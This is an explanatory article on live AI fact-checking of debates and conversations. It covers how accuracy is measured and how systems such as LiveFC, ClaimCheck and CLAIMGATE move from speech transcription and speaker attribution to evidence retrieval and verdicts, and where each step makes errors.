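# Live AI Fact-Checking of Human Speech and Its Effects on Discourse

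## What live fact-checking is and how its accuracy is measured

Live fact-checking means judging factual claims during the event where people make them, such as a debate, speech, broadcast or private conversation. A human or automatic checker picks out a claim, compares it with evidence and gives it a verdict such as "supported", "contradicted" or "not covered". The verdict reaches its audience within seconds or minutes.

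Ordinary fact-checking is far slower. According to *The Role of Context in Detecting Previously Fact-Checked Claims* (2021), checking a single nontrivial claim takes anywhere from a day or two to a week or two. Even a team working quickly needs hours. During the 2019 Democratic primary debates, FactCheck.org's staff noted claims as candidates made them but usually posted the finished story around 2 a.m., according to the University of Pennsylvania, which houses the project. Automation has shortened the wait, but some automated checks would still arrive after a debate had ended. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, tested their software on 174 claims less than 24 hours old, and Caulfield (2026), in *Manual fact-checking is over*, left an AI agent to work through 82 photographs overnight.

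Human teams meet the live deadline mostly by doing the work beforehand. *How PolitiFact handled fact-checking live for the first time* reports that an editor at PolitiFact, a US fact-checking site, called the word "live" "a misnomer" after the site's first attempt. During the 2024 election debates, the British charity Full Fact used a shared file of earlier verdicts, which had grown to 22,785 words by polling day, according to its *Multitasking, AI tools and 22,785 words of preparation* (2025). This approach works more often than one might expect because politicians repeat themselves, but new claims are harder to check live.

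### Four settings

Live checking happens in four settings, which differ mainly in who stands between an error and the audience.

A human team can publish verdicts during a live event. PolitiFact arranged with the television station WMTW to do this for Maine's Senate debate in October 2026, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Full Fact uses between four and ten people for such an event, and at least two of them normally review each text before it is published.

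Software can assist a team like that while humans handle publication. Full Fact's tools supply a transcript and flag claims that resemble old ones. *What is the future of automated fact-checking?* (Abels, 2022) describes a program that the Spanish fact-checkers at Newtral use to transcribe audio and detect statements worth checking, along with similar tools from Argentina and Brazil. *LiveFC* (V and Setty, 2024) describes a system that also retrieves evidence and proposes a verdict, which Danish fact-checkers piloted during the European Parliament election of June 2024.

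Software can also show verdicts to the public without an editor reviewing them first. Squash, built at Duke University, was meant to do this by matching politicians' sentences to published fact-checks and putting a summary on the screen. Adair (2021), in *The lessons of Squash, our groundbreaking automated fact-checking platform*, recounts that it made errors often enough that the team added a tool for a human to reject bad matches. This change moved Squash back toward the assisted setting.

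Finally, a private assistant can follow a conversation and inform one person. Gupta, Aritonang and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling-the-Facts*, studied a smartwatch that vibrates when someone nearby makes a false claim. According to MIT Media Lab's *Feeling-the-Facts* project page, the working prototype, FactNudger, vibrates only if it finds credible contrary evidence and the claim could really affect the wearer's health, money or safety. Forcha, Kaje Kusumadhara and colleagues (2026), in *CLAIMGATE*, built an assistant for traffic stops and medical visits that keeps all audio on the user's computer. A wrong verdict from a private assistant embarrasses no one in public, but no editor can catch it, and it may mislead someone into refusing a police search or a vaccine.

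### What makes a statement checkable

Suppose a candidate says in a debate, "We created 200,000 jobs last year because we cut business taxes, and that is what a fair economy looks like." The sentence contains a number, a causal claim and a value judgement, and a fact-checker has to treat each one differently.

The number is the easiest part to check. A checker can compare it with official employment figures, although someone still has to decide whether "created" means new posts or the net rise, and which twelve months count as last year. The causal claim is also checkable in principle. In *Towards Automated Factchecking*, Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues (2018) worked with Full Fact to sort sentences from British political television into seven types, including quantities, laws, predictions and "correlation or causation". But employment can rise after a tax cut for other reasons, so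 the checker needs an estimate of what would have happened without the cut. Within seconds, the only verdict it can honestly give will often be "not covered". Statistics can't test the claim about fairness, although they could have tested a claim that income inequality fell.

Whether a statement can be checked depends partly on its wording. Under the annotation guidelines in *Claim Check-Worthiness Detection* (2024), a causal statement is verifiable only if it names the cause. "This is why the beaches haven't closed in Florida" fails because the listener has to guess what "this" is. *AFaCTA* (Ni, Shi and colleagues, 2024) defines a statement as verifiable if it gives enough specific detail to guide a fact-checker's search. By that definition, the candidate's whole sentence counts as a factual claim, because the fact in it can be checked even though it comes with an opinion. Similarly, a false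 medical claim is still false when the speaker puts "I believe" in front of it.

A single label for the whole sentence would be misleading, so many systems split it into separate claims first. But if they split it into "we created 200,000 jobs" and "we cut business taxes", both claims may be true while the causal link that made the sentence persuasive, expressed by "because", is lost. The guidelines in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) count such a split as unfaithful, since the separate claims must preserve any causal link stated in the original.

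A check-worthy claim is one that can be tested and is important enough to test. Importance is a matter of opinion, so Konstantinovskiy and colleagues left it out of their annotation scheme and let editors judge it. People also disagree about which claims a sentence contains, though identifying them seems mechanical. In *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings*, Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues (2025) gave three annotators the same 100 sentences from the Israeli parliament, and all three agreed on the claims in only 65. Researchers score automatic claim detection against lists of claims that people have identified, so this disagreement affects any score.

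In the British television sample, about 55% of sentences were not claims, so they contained nothing to check. Roughly 10% stated a quantity, and under 3% asserted a correlation or a cause.

### ClaimReview and the path to automation

Software can reuse existing fact-checks if it can find them. ClaimReview, a tagging format, makes this possible. A fact-checker adds a short piece of code to an article that records who made the claim, what it was and what the checker concluded. Schema.org, which maintains shared vocabularies for labelling web pages, defines the central field, *claimReviewed*, as a short summary of the claims under review. The format dates from 2015, when Glenn Kessler, the Washington Post's fact-checker, wanted Google to highlight fact-checks in search results. Staff from Google and Schema.org then developed the format with Bill Adair of Duke University, according to Duke Reporters'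 Lab's *A better ClaimReview to grow a global fact-check database*.

The tags let programs search thousands of separate articles. Duke Reporters' Lab's *What exactly is the Fact-Check Insights dataset?* describes a downloadable collection of more than 200,000 fact-checks. Google decided in 2025 to stop displaying the tags in its search results, but the format is open and fact-checkers can still use it, according to Poynter (2025). The number of tagged articles fell slightly, from about 40,500 in the first five months of 2024 to about 38,000 in the same months of 2025 (Duke Reporters' Lab, 2025).

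The database has two weaknesses for live use. First, its coverage is thin. In a late test on a news conference by President Biden, Squash produced two matches in over an hour. Second, a match gives a verdict on an earlier statement, perhaps by another speaker citing a different figure, which is why Adair's team labelled its pop-ups "Related fact-check".

People wanted such pop-ups before the technology existed. Soon after Adair started PolitiFact in 2007, readers asked to see its verdicts appear on live television, and Adair mocked up the idea in PowerPoint. The first browser pop-ups came in 2016 with an extension named FactPopUp. Around 2019, Squash began automatically matching speech to fact-checks in the ClaimReview database. From about 2024, developers used language models to search for evidence, so systems could check claims that no one had already fact-checked. In LiveFC, a language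 model writes the search questions and a smaller model compares the results with the claim. By 2026, FactNudger was running web checks for a watch, and CLAIMGATE ran the whole process on one desktop computer, using a fixed library of legal or medical texts.

### Ten claims and what to count

Reports on these systems use several measures, and a system can score well on one and poorly on another. One measure is latency, the time between the end of a statement and the appearance of its verdict. In an invented example, software checks ten claims in a debate, six true and four false, and good evidence exists for all ten.

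| Claim | In fact | Verdict shown | Latency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | Supported | 2 s | Right |
| 2 | True | Supported | 3 s | Right |
| 3 | True | Supported | 2 s | Right |
| 4 | True | Supported | 4 s | Right |
| 5 | True | Contradicted | 3 s | False flag (serious error) |
| 6 | True | None | – | Abstention |
| 7 | False | Contradicted | 5 s | Right |
| 8 | False | Contradicted | 3 s | Right |
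| 9 | False | Supported | 21 s | Serious error |
| 10 | False | None | – | Abstention |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are right. The software flagged three claims as false (5, 7 and 8) and was right about two, so its precision is 2/3, or 67%. Recall is the share of relevant items found. The software flagged two of the four false claims, so its recall is 50%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 57% here. A harmonic mean is closer to the lower number than a simple average would be.

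F1 does not show how many true claims a program marks as false. A program that called all ten claims false would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 40% and the same F1 of 57%, even though it had marked six true claims as false. This is why false flags, meaning true claims marked as false, are counted separately, as are serious errors, which also include false claims marked as true. The table has one false flag and two serious errors. Those two errors are 20% of all claims but 25% of the eight verdicts shown, so readers need to know which denominator an evaluation uses.

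Precision also depends on what share of the speakers' claims are true. The software in the table wrongly flags one true claim in six and catches half the false ones. If it checks 100 claims, 90 of them true, it will produce 15 false flags and 5 correct ones. The same software's precision drops from 67% to 25%. Test sets are commonly half falsehoods, so precision measured on them is a poor guide to how often an alert will be right in a conversation where most claims are true.

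Abstention is the choice to give no verdict when the evidence does not settle the claim. It lowers recall but protects against serious errors. Forcha and colleagues measured both effects by testing CLAIMGATE on 141 traffic-law claims they had written in a spoken style. Asked directly for a verdict, the language model was right on 78.7% of claims and made 13 serious errors. In the other method, the model restated the claim and quoted the relevant rule, and ordinary program code derived the verdict. Serious errors fell to 5, and the system caught 39 of the 59 contradicted claims, down from 45. Accuracy barely reflected these changes, rising only to 80.1%.

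A fact-checking system can abstain even when it has the evidence it needs. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) examined 34 written claims that had a clear answer but that their system had labelled "not enough information". The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of these, and on the other 18 it gave a decisive verdict that the system's safety rules overturned. A high abstention rate can therefore result from caution, too few sources or a fault in the system.

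Latency figures also need scrutiny, because developers start timing at different moments. CLAIMGATE's median latency is 1.86 seconds, measured from when the software closes a segment of speech, which it does after a 3.5-second pause or at 35 words. If a speaker makes a claim and then stops talking, the listener waits more than five seconds for a verdict. FactNudger's mean of about 3.5 seconds is measured from the end of speech. Averages can also mislead. In the table, the median latency is 3 seconds, but claim 9 alone raises the mean to 5.4 seconds, and its verdict is so late that it might well appear under someone else's sentence.

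All these measures require a reference answer. V and Setty compared LiveFC with PolitiFact on the first US presidential debate of 2024 and reported an F1 of about 84%, averaged over true and false claims. This score measures agreement with one organisation on the 30 claims it chose. LiveFC labelled 691 claims that night, so the great majority of its labels had no PolitiFact verdict to be compared with.

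Error counts don't measure how live verdicts affect a debate. Open questions include how often systems make mistakes when speech is real, noisy and fast, whether viewers believe the verdicts on screen, and whether a false flag makes them trust a truthful speaker less. Speakers who expect to be checked might become more accurate, or they might say less, become vaguer, or choose claims that no database covers. Someone also has to decide which sources count as evidence. Researchers have studied audiences and speakers mainly through slower, human fact-checks and labels on online posts, so it is unclear how far their findings apply to live speech.

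## How a system gets from sound to verdict

LiveFC is useful to follow step by step because V and Setty published its models, settings and prompts. Its models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers now have newer ones for most of the steps, but the steps themselves have changed less. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (Chun, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a sequence that most fact-checking systems share: detect a claim, retrieve evidence, verify the claim and explain the verdict. With live speech, a system must first transcribe the words and work out who said them.

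Suppose that in a 2026 mayoral debate in the invented city of Eastmere, a challenger named Reyes says of Mayor Cole, "And under him, you know, rents here have doubled in four years."

### Who said what

LiveFC receives the debate as an online stream cut into short segments. A detector picks out the stretches that contain speech, and Whisper-large-v3, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, transcribes them with timestamps.

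Whisper works best on complete recordings. As *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR* (2026) notes, Whisper was not designed for streaming, so live systems have to feed it short pieces of audio and join up the results. Newer recognisers do not need this workaround. Voxtral Realtime was trained to transcribe speech as it arrives, and *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) reports that the model matches Whisper's accuracy with a delay of 480 milliseconds.

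Another approach is to start early with a recogniser that normally needs the whole utterance. In *Decode Early, Verify Late* (Kim, 2026), the recogniser drafts a transcript while the person is still talking, then checks the latest draft against the complete audio in a single pass. With the Qwen3-ASR model, the final text arrived a median of 22 to 26 milliseconds after the speaker stopped. Its word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the length of the correct transcript, was about 1.8% on short recordings of people talking to voice assistants. Whisper-large-v3's rate was 3.6% on complete recordings and 6.1% in its usual streaming form, although default settings caused most of that increase. Debates are harder to transcribe than requests to a voice assistant, but transcription need no longer cause much of the delay.

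While Whisper transcribes, a second program works out which voice is speaking, a task called speaker diarisation. Every 500 milliseconds it analyses the latest five seconds of audio, so it processes each moment of speech about ten times. A neural network divides the five seconds into short frames and estimates the probability that each voice is active. LiveFC counts a voice as speaking if its probability is above 0.65. Two voices can pass this threshold at once, which lets the program handle interruptions. A lower threshold would detect more quiet interjections, but also more voices that aren't there.

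The network's labels hold only within one five-second buffer. "Voice 1" may be Reyes now and Cole half a second later. To keep track of people, LiveFC turns each active voice into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes how it sounds. It compares these with one centroid for each known speaker, which is roughly the average of that person's earlier embeddings. It then chooses the assignment with the smallest total distance:

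$$m^{*} = \arg\min_{m \in M} \sum_{i=1}^{l} d\big(m(i), e_i\big)$$

Here *l* is the number of active voices, *e*ᵢ is the embedding of voice *i*, *m*(*i*) is the centroid assigned to that voice, and *d* is the distance between the two. *M* contains every assignment in which no two voices share a centroid.

That last condition can change which speaker a voice is matched to. Suppose voice 1 is 0.30 from Reyes's centroid and 0.35 from Cole's, while voice 2 is 0.20 from Reyes's and 0.60 from Cole's. Both voices are closer to Reyes, but they can't both be her. Matching voice 1 to Reyes and voice 2 to Cole gives a total of 0.90, while matching voice 1 to Cole and voice 2 to Reyes gives 0.55, so LiveFC uses the second match. If a voice is more than 0.75 from every centroid, LiveFC adds a new speaker. V and Setty chose this figure so that LiveFC would not count someone as a new speaker after a slight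 change of tone.

The system then uses timestamps to match each stretch of text to a speaker. It labels the speaker with something like "speaker 2", and a person or another program still has to attach Reyes's name to that label.

Some developers still use the same diarisation tools, Pyannote and Diart. Burke built a system on them with hearing aids in mind in *Target Speaker Identification* (2026). But Torgashov and Köpüklü argue in *FASTDIAR* (2026) that processing the same audio ten times is wasteful. Their program reads the stream once and runs five times faster than real time on a single processor thread.

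NVIDIA's newest diarisation model does not need the separate matching step. *Nemotron 3 Diarization* (Medennikov, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a single network that predicts which of up to eight speakers are active in every 10 milliseconds of audio. A store of earlier speech helps it keep each person's label the same. The model loses fairly little accuracy when it works live. In the paper's tests, cutting the audio buffer from 30.4 seconds to 0.32 seconds raised the error rate by 0.8 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the recordings.

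### From a sentence to search questions

LiveFC next splits the transcript into sentences, and Mistral-7B, a small language model, rewrites each one so that it makes sense on its own. The model is prompted to replace pronouns and vague dates with what they refer to, cut redundant words and keep quotations as far as possible. Reyes's sentence should become "Rents in Eastmere doubled between 2022 and 2026, while Cole was mayor", which replaces "him" and "here" with names a search engine can use.

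The model needs the earlier conversation to fill in such references. Chun and colleagues tested how much context helps on 1,000 two-speaker dialogues, using a program that judged claims from text. Its F1 score was 0.68 when it read only the 15 seconds before a claim and 0.71 when it read the whole dialogue. A live system could not get all of that gain, because the whole dialogue includes what people said after the claim.

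Rewriting can also change the claim. If Reyes had said "nearly doubled" and the model dropped "nearly", every later step would check a statement she never made. For that reason, Forcha and colleagues left rewriting out of CLAIMGATE and passed the raw transcript to the claim detector.

LiveFC then classifies the rewritten sentence as check-worthy or not. It uses XLM-RoBERTa-Large, a multilingual model far smaller than today's leading language models. The developers trained this model further on labelled sentences, some of them from ClaimBuster, a project that began in 2014 at the University of Texas at Arlington.

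ClaimBuster's main contribution was this filtering step. In *Toward Automated Fact-Checking*, Hassan, Arslan and colleagues (2017) divided sentences from US presidential debates into three classes. "But I think it's time to talk about the future" contains no factual claim. "Next Tuesday is Election day" is factual, but hardly anyone needs it checked. "He voted against the first Gulf War" is factual and worth checking.

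The team paid people who followed US politics, mostly students, professors and journalists, to label the sentences. To find careless labellers, it mixed in sentences that three experts had already classified. Of 374 participants, 86 met the standard for top quality, which suggests that the task is harder than the examples make it look. The team then trained ClaimBuster on the labels to score any new sentence by the estimated probability that it is check-worthy.

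During the 2016 election debates, a device captured the television closed captions, and ClaimBuster scored each sentence as it came in. It posted the top-scoring claims to a website and Twitter, and human fact-checkers could then decide what to do with them. A score is more useful to fact-checkers than a yes or no because a team with time for ten claims can take the top ten.

The collection later grew to 23,533 statements from debates between 1960 and 2016, according to *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (2020). LiveFC's filter therefore learned partly from people's judgments of what mattered in American presidential debates. V and Setty added other material, including sentences from Factiverse, the company that hosts LiveFC.

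On 100 test sentences from Factiverse, LiveFC's filter reached an F1 of 0.90, averaged over the two classes. GPT-4 reached 0.70 and Mistral-7B 0.59. But the filter had been trained on sentences from the same source, while the language models had only a short prompt explaining what to look for. People disagree about which claims are important, so some of the gap probably comes from the filter's training on Factiverse's preferences. The comparison also doesn't show how a language model from 2026 would do.

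LiveFC rewrites sentences before filtering them, so its language model has to process every greeting and joke in the debate. CLAIMGATE filters first, so most speech never reaches its language model.

If a claim passes the filter, Mistral-7B turns it into search questions. The prompt's example is a claim that a politician was suspended from one party because he belonged to another. The model should generate one question about whether he was suspended and another about why, so that the search also covers the claimed cause. For Reyes's claim, suitable questions would be "How much did average rents in Eastmere rise between 2022 and 2026?" and "Was Cole mayor throughout that period?"

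### Five passages and a vote

LiveFC sends the questions to Google, Bing, Wikipedia, the search engine You.com and Semantic Scholar, which covers 212 million scholarly articles. It also searches Factiverse's collection of about 280,000 earlier fact-checks. LiveFC then removes duplicates, and a ranking model sorts the passages by relevance.

Another version of XLM-RoBERTa-Large then compares the claim with one passage at a time and labels the passage as supporting or refuting the claim. Researchers call this task natural language inference. The label that most passages receive becomes the verdict, which LiveFC displays with the evidence and a short summary.

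Suppose the search for Reyes's claim returns these five passages:

| Passage | What it reports | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| City housing office | Average rent rose from €800 to €1,200, or 50% | Refutes |
| National statistics agency | Rents in the surrounding region rose 38% | Refutes |
| Local newspaper | Tenants in the harbour district say their rents doubled | Supports |
| Property blog | Rents in Eastmere have doubled (no source given) | Supports |
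| Reyes's campaign website | Rents doubled under Cole | Supports |

The vote is three to two, so the verdict is "supported". But the only citywide figure for average rents comes from the housing office, and it shows a 50% rise. Each judgement in the table is reasonable if you look only at its passage. The verdict is wrong because the system gives a campaign website and an unsourced blog the same weight as official figures, and treats one district as the whole city.

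Voting helps when passages are independent. If each judgement has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of five will be right about 84% of the time. But if all five passages repeat the same source, the chance stays at 70%. In politics, a campaign repeats a line and supporters and news sites copy it, so a popular false claim can collect more supporting passages than a correction that few people repeat.

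Now suppose Eastmere publishes no rent figures. The search finds five passages about tenant protests, a housing shortage and a proposal for rent control, but none gives the size of the increase. A careful checker would label the claim "not covered". LiveFC can't, because it has only two labels, "supported" and "disputed". V and Setty reason that the ranking step has already removed unrelated passages, but a passage can be about rents in Eastmere without showing whether they doubled.

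In an invented example, a model with a third label might give one of these passages a 6% probability of supporting the claim, 5% of refuting it and 89% of not containing enough information. Removing the third label and scaling the other two to total 100% gives 55% for support and 45% for refutation. A passage with almost no information about the claim now counts as support. LiveFC's model learned only two labels from the start, but it also has to choose between support and refutation for every passage.

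The vote then hides how weak each judgement was, because 55% counts as much as 99%. With five passages and two labels, there is always a majority, even if every judgement is a coin toss, and in that case all five will agree about one time in sixteen. The audience would see the same "supported" label whether the evidence was a table of official statistics or five articles about protests. V and Setty plan to add finer labels, such as one for conflicting evidence.

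The LiveFC paper also tested this final step separately, on the 38 of its 100 test sentences that were check-worthy claims with a known answer. Of these, 26 were true and 12 were false. LiveFC's model got 28 right (74%) and GPT-4 got 24 (63%), while a program that always answered "supported" would have got 26. The LiveFC model's F1, averaged over true and false claims, was 0.71. With a sample this small, its real accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 85%.

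### Old verdicts and new searches

LiveFC searches for evidence after someone makes a claim. The main alternative is claim matching, which Squash uses. The software ranks earlier fact-checks by how similar they are to the new sentence in wording or meaning, and shows the verdict from the best match if it is close enough.

Matching is fast because a human has already done the research, and the system only has to search a fixed collection. CLAIMGATE, for example, searches its legal texts in about 14 milliseconds. When the match is correct, the audience also gets a professional's verdict backed by a full article.

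The difficulty is that many claims have no existing fact-check to match. *Assisting the Human Fact-Checkers* (Shaar, Georgiev and colleagues, 2021) compared seven speeches and interviews from 2017 and 2018 with a database of more than 16,600 claims that PolitiFact had checked. Of the 5,054 sentences in the transcripts, annotators kept 700 that at least one of them thought might be worth checking. The database could settle only 125 of these, or 18%. People judged which matches settled a claim, so software would do worse unless it judged as well as they did.

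Many fact-checks that resemble a new claim don't help determine whether it is true. In one interview, Donald Trump said that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, was getting members of the gang MS-13 out "by the thousands". PolitiFact had already rated an almost identical statement mostly false, so the annotators could mark this one false. PolitiFact also checked Trump's claim that he had watched ICE "liberate towns" from MS-13, and rated it false. That check concerns the same agency and gang, but it doesn't cover how many people were removed.

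An earlier fact-check may not settle a new claim, even when the two claims seem to contradict each other. Trump said that US business tax rates were among the highest in the world. PolitiFact had checked Barack Obama's statement that, because of loopholes, businesses effectively paid one of the lowest. Trump's claim is about the official rate and Obama's is about what companies actually pay, so they could both be true. PolitiFact had also rated Obama's statement only half true, so it would be a poor basis for judging another claim.

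A real match helps a lot when one exists, though. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna and Yan (2025) tested 15 language models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. Web search improved the models' verdicts only moderately, even though the fact-checks were available online. Giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's work more than tripled their average F1. But those summaries covered claims that PolitiFact had already settled, so the test didn't measure how well the models would judge a new one.

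A system that searches for fresh evidence can check new claims, but its verdict depends heavily on what the search finds. Researchers often measure this with AVeriTeC, a benchmark of more than 4,500 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations. Its four verdicts are supported, refuted, conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, and not enough evidence. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Chen, He and Li, 2026) reports that published systems that search for their own evidence label between 54.2% and 72.8% of these claims correctly. When researchers supply the evidence human annotators collected, accuracy rises above 81.6%.

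*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on a wider range of subjects. Replacing search results with the annotators' evidence improved accuracy by 14 to 22 percentage points. On claims about climate change from social media, language models were less accurate with retrieved evidence than without any. The search had to match informal posts to scientific abstracts, and it often returned the wrong ones. A similar mismatch arises when a live system uses a speaker's casual wording to search for official statistics.

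### Searching again when evidence is missing

In *ClaimCheck*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2025) tried to improve the search without a large model. ClaimCheck runs on Qwen3-4B, a language model that fits on a consumer graphics card. It works on written claims, so in a live system it would run after transcription and filtering.

ClaimCheck first plans its searches. For Reyes's claim, it might search for average rents in Eastmere in 2022 and 2026. The public demonstration collects the top three results for each query. The model summarises each article in at most five sentences and throws out any that don't help. It then combines the summaries into one analysis and checks whether anything is missing. If the articles give the 2026 rent but not the 2022 rent, it can write a new query for the missing figure and repeat the process. It chooses a verdict only after these steps.

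Where LiveFC takes a vote, ClaimCheck's model assesses all the evidence together, so it can give more weight to the housing office than to the blog and take into account that the newspaper covers only one district. It can also return "not enough evidence".

On AVeriTeC's 500 development claims, ClaimCheck got 76.4% right. Always answering "refuted" would get 61%, because most claims that reach fact-checkers are false, and Qwen3-4B got 52% without any evidence. Using a model eight times larger made no clear difference, although Putta and colleagues tested it on only 100 claims. Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy from 54% to 75% on the same 100 claims.

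Scores on this benchmark have moved little since then. Chen and colleagues gave a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, instructions based on the news agency AFP's fact-checking guidelines and reached 76.9%. The guidelines helped mostly by improving the model's searches. Neither team used one of the strongest models of late 2026, so these results don't show the limit of what AI can do.

The benchmark's ambiguous labels may also hold scores down. Putta and colleagues estimate that they limit accuracy to around 80%. For example, the benchmark labels "Joe Biden wants to ban fracking" as refuted but "Joe Biden said he wants to ban fracking in the US" as conflicting evidence. The scores above 81.6% with supplied evidence suggest that 80% isn't a strict limit, but a system could still lose points on such claims for a sensible answer.

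ClaimCheck's rule for unsupported claims would be risky in a live debate. Under its prompt, the model should return "refuted" if no credible source supports a claim, and use "not enough evidence" only as a last resort. This suits AVeriTeC, where only 7% of the development claims are labeled "not enough evidence". But if a minister announces a true figure that the government published an hour earlier, a search may find no support for it yet, and ClaimCheck could label the claim "refuted".

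Speed is the other problem. ClaimCheck takes an average of 66 seconds per claim on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip, and 79 seconds on a consumer card. On the H100, one copy would need almost 13 hours to check the 691 claims that LiveFC labelled in one 90-minute debate. About nine copies running in parallel could keep up, but the average verdict would still arrive more than a minute after the claim.

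Searching the web can be faster than that. Putta and colleagues timed GPT-4o with its built-in search at about one second per claim, and it got 74.6% right. However, they couldn't stop it from finding articles published after the claim, including the fact-checks that supplied the right answers. No such article exists when a politician says something new in a debate. ClaimCheck searched only for documents published before each claim, so its score is a better guide to live use.

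A system can also combine the two designs by looking for an old verdict first and searching for evidence only if it finds none. ClaimBuster's developers planned it this way. *REMOD* (2021) describes one part of ClaimBuster that searched existing fact-checks and another that turned claims into questions for Google and Wolfram Alpha, a service that answers factual queries from structured data. Checking old verdicts first saves time on familiar claims, and the evidence search still covers new ones. But the software has to decide when an old claim is close enough to count as a match. If it accepts a loose match, such as the one about ICE liberating towns, it will immediately show the wrong verdict and skip the search that might have corrected it.

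## Errors in hearing, attributing and selecting claims

Suppose Mayor Cole says in the Eastmere debate that the city has cut bus fares by 15%, and the speech recogniser writes 50%. The search finds the official figure of 15%, so viewers see a true statement labelled "contradicted". Every step after transcription worked properly, but the system was checking a claim Cole never made. Squash had the same problem when it tried to match misheard sentences.

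### Misheard words

The best speech recognisers get about 2% of words wrong in read speech and 5% to 12% in spontaneous speech, according to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026). The chance of an error is higher for a whole claim than for a single word. If each word in a 12-word sentence had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 46% of such sentences would contain an error. Real errors cluster in difficult passages, so they affect fewer sentences than this, and many don't change the meaning.

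Word error rate doesn't separate harmless errors from serious ones. *Who Spoke What When?* (Tawara, Cornell and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from meeting transcripts. In one, the speaker said "it is lovely" and the transcript reads "it is not", which is an error rate of 33% because one word in three is wrong. In the other, the software added "yeah yeah yeah" to the end of a six-word sentence, which is an error rate of 50% although the meaning is the same.

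Fact-checkers depend heavily on names and numbers, and speech recognisers often get these wrong. *OSynth* (2026) found that names, numbers and technical terms accounted for about two thirds of an OpenAI system's errors in meeting transcripts. A list of workplace jargon helped the system get names and terms right but helped less with numbers. A debate checker could likewise load the names of candidates, towns and bills beforehand, but nobody can list in advance the figures that candidates will cite.

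A transcription system with a low overall error rate can still get many names wrong. In the dictation tests of *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), every system got names right less often than other words. The largest gap was 9.7 percentage points, but it added only about 0.2 points to that system's word error rate because names made up just 183 of the 10,776 words. Much of the gap came from whispered messages and recordings with a fan running, so good microphones should help, but they may not be enough for political speech. *Swiss Parliaments Corpus Re-Imagined (SPC_R)* (2025) reports that most of the remaining Whisper errors that make Swiss German transcripts harder to understand are in names, though this is based on its developers' experience, not a count.

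Some speakers get worse transcripts than others. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine openly available models on about 26,500 recordings of Americans reading the same sentences, so differences in vocabulary can't explain the results. All nine models made the most errors on Black speakers. Even the most accurate, a version of Qwen3-ASR, got 8.5% of Black speakers' words wrong, against 2.8% for white speakers.

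Whisper-large-v3, the speech recogniser in LiveFC, had an error rate of 19% on a separate set of 511 sentences read in Indian accents. About half of those errors were added words that the speaker had not said. Most of the additions were repeated phrases or small connecting words, but some changed the meaning. For example, a sentence about growing "sea monkeys" ended up as "go and see what happens". Additions like this are especially risky for a fact-checker because they read like normal speech. The five newer models in the test, which all use a large language model to produce the text, added far fewer words.

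Background noise can widen the gap in speech recognition errors between accents. In *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash got between 7% and 10% of words wrong for US, British and Indian accents in quiet recordings. With other voices in the background, its error rate rose to roughly 24–27% for US accents and 38–43% for Indian ones, though some of these estimates are imprecise. A debate checker with a similar gap will probably give more wrong verdicts for some candidates than for others, even if it judges every transcript equally well.

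### Interruptions and wrong speakers

Suppose Reyes says, "You cut the fire service," while Cole talks over her, saying, "We hired forty firefighters." A recogniser might keep only one sentence, or merge them into "You cut forty firefighters", which neither candidate said.

Tawara and colleagues measured how overlapping speech affects transcription of office meetings with three to seven people. The best single-microphone system got 29% of words wrong in segments with overlapping speech and 8% in segments with one speaker. They also prompted Gemini 3.0 Flash, a general-purpose model, to write a transcript with speaker labels. When words attributed to the wrong speaker also counted as errors, its overall error rate was 39%, compared with 23% for the best single-microphone system.

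When people talk over each other, speech recognition software often drops one of the voices. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) describes a model that deleted close to 40% of the words in overlapping English speech and recovered only about 18% of what the second speaker said. In a debate, a fact-checker relying on such a model could check only one side of a heated exchange.

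Meetings are a harsh test, however. About 29% of the speech in Tawara and colleagues' office recordings overlapped. *Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) used a collection of online videos, including television programmes and press events, in which an average of only 3.5% of the speech overlapped. Candidates may interrupt each other most when they disagree about a fact, so this average could understate the problem for a fact-checker.

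Using several microphones also helps. With them, the best system in Tawara and colleagues' office test cut the error rate from 23% to under 15%, and a broadcaster that records each candidate on a separate channel could probably do better still. A private assistant may not have such equipment. *The SLT 2026 SmartGlasses Challenge* (2026) tested recognisers on two-person conversations recorded with smart glasses, and the mean character error rate rose from 8.6% to 14.2% as overlapping speech increased from under 5% to over 15%.

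A transcript can have every word right and still name the wrong speaker, which can turn a true claim into a false one. This would happen if Reyes truthfully said "I voted against the stadium" and the software attributed it to Cole, who voted for it. The usual measure of such mistakes is the diarisation error rate, the share of speaking time that the software misses, wrongly detects or assigns to the wrong person. Lanzendörfer and colleagues tested systems on 197 hours of recordings in five languages. The best system overall had an error rate of 11.2%, and another had a rate of 5.2% on the online videos.

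The most common error was missed speech. The missed parts averaged about 350 milliseconds, long enough to lose a "no" or a "not", and were mostly at the edges of longer stretches of speech.

Error rates also vary with the room where speech is recorded. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports an error rate of 7.6% across seven US city council meetings, but 17% to 22% in one city's noisier subcommittee recordings.

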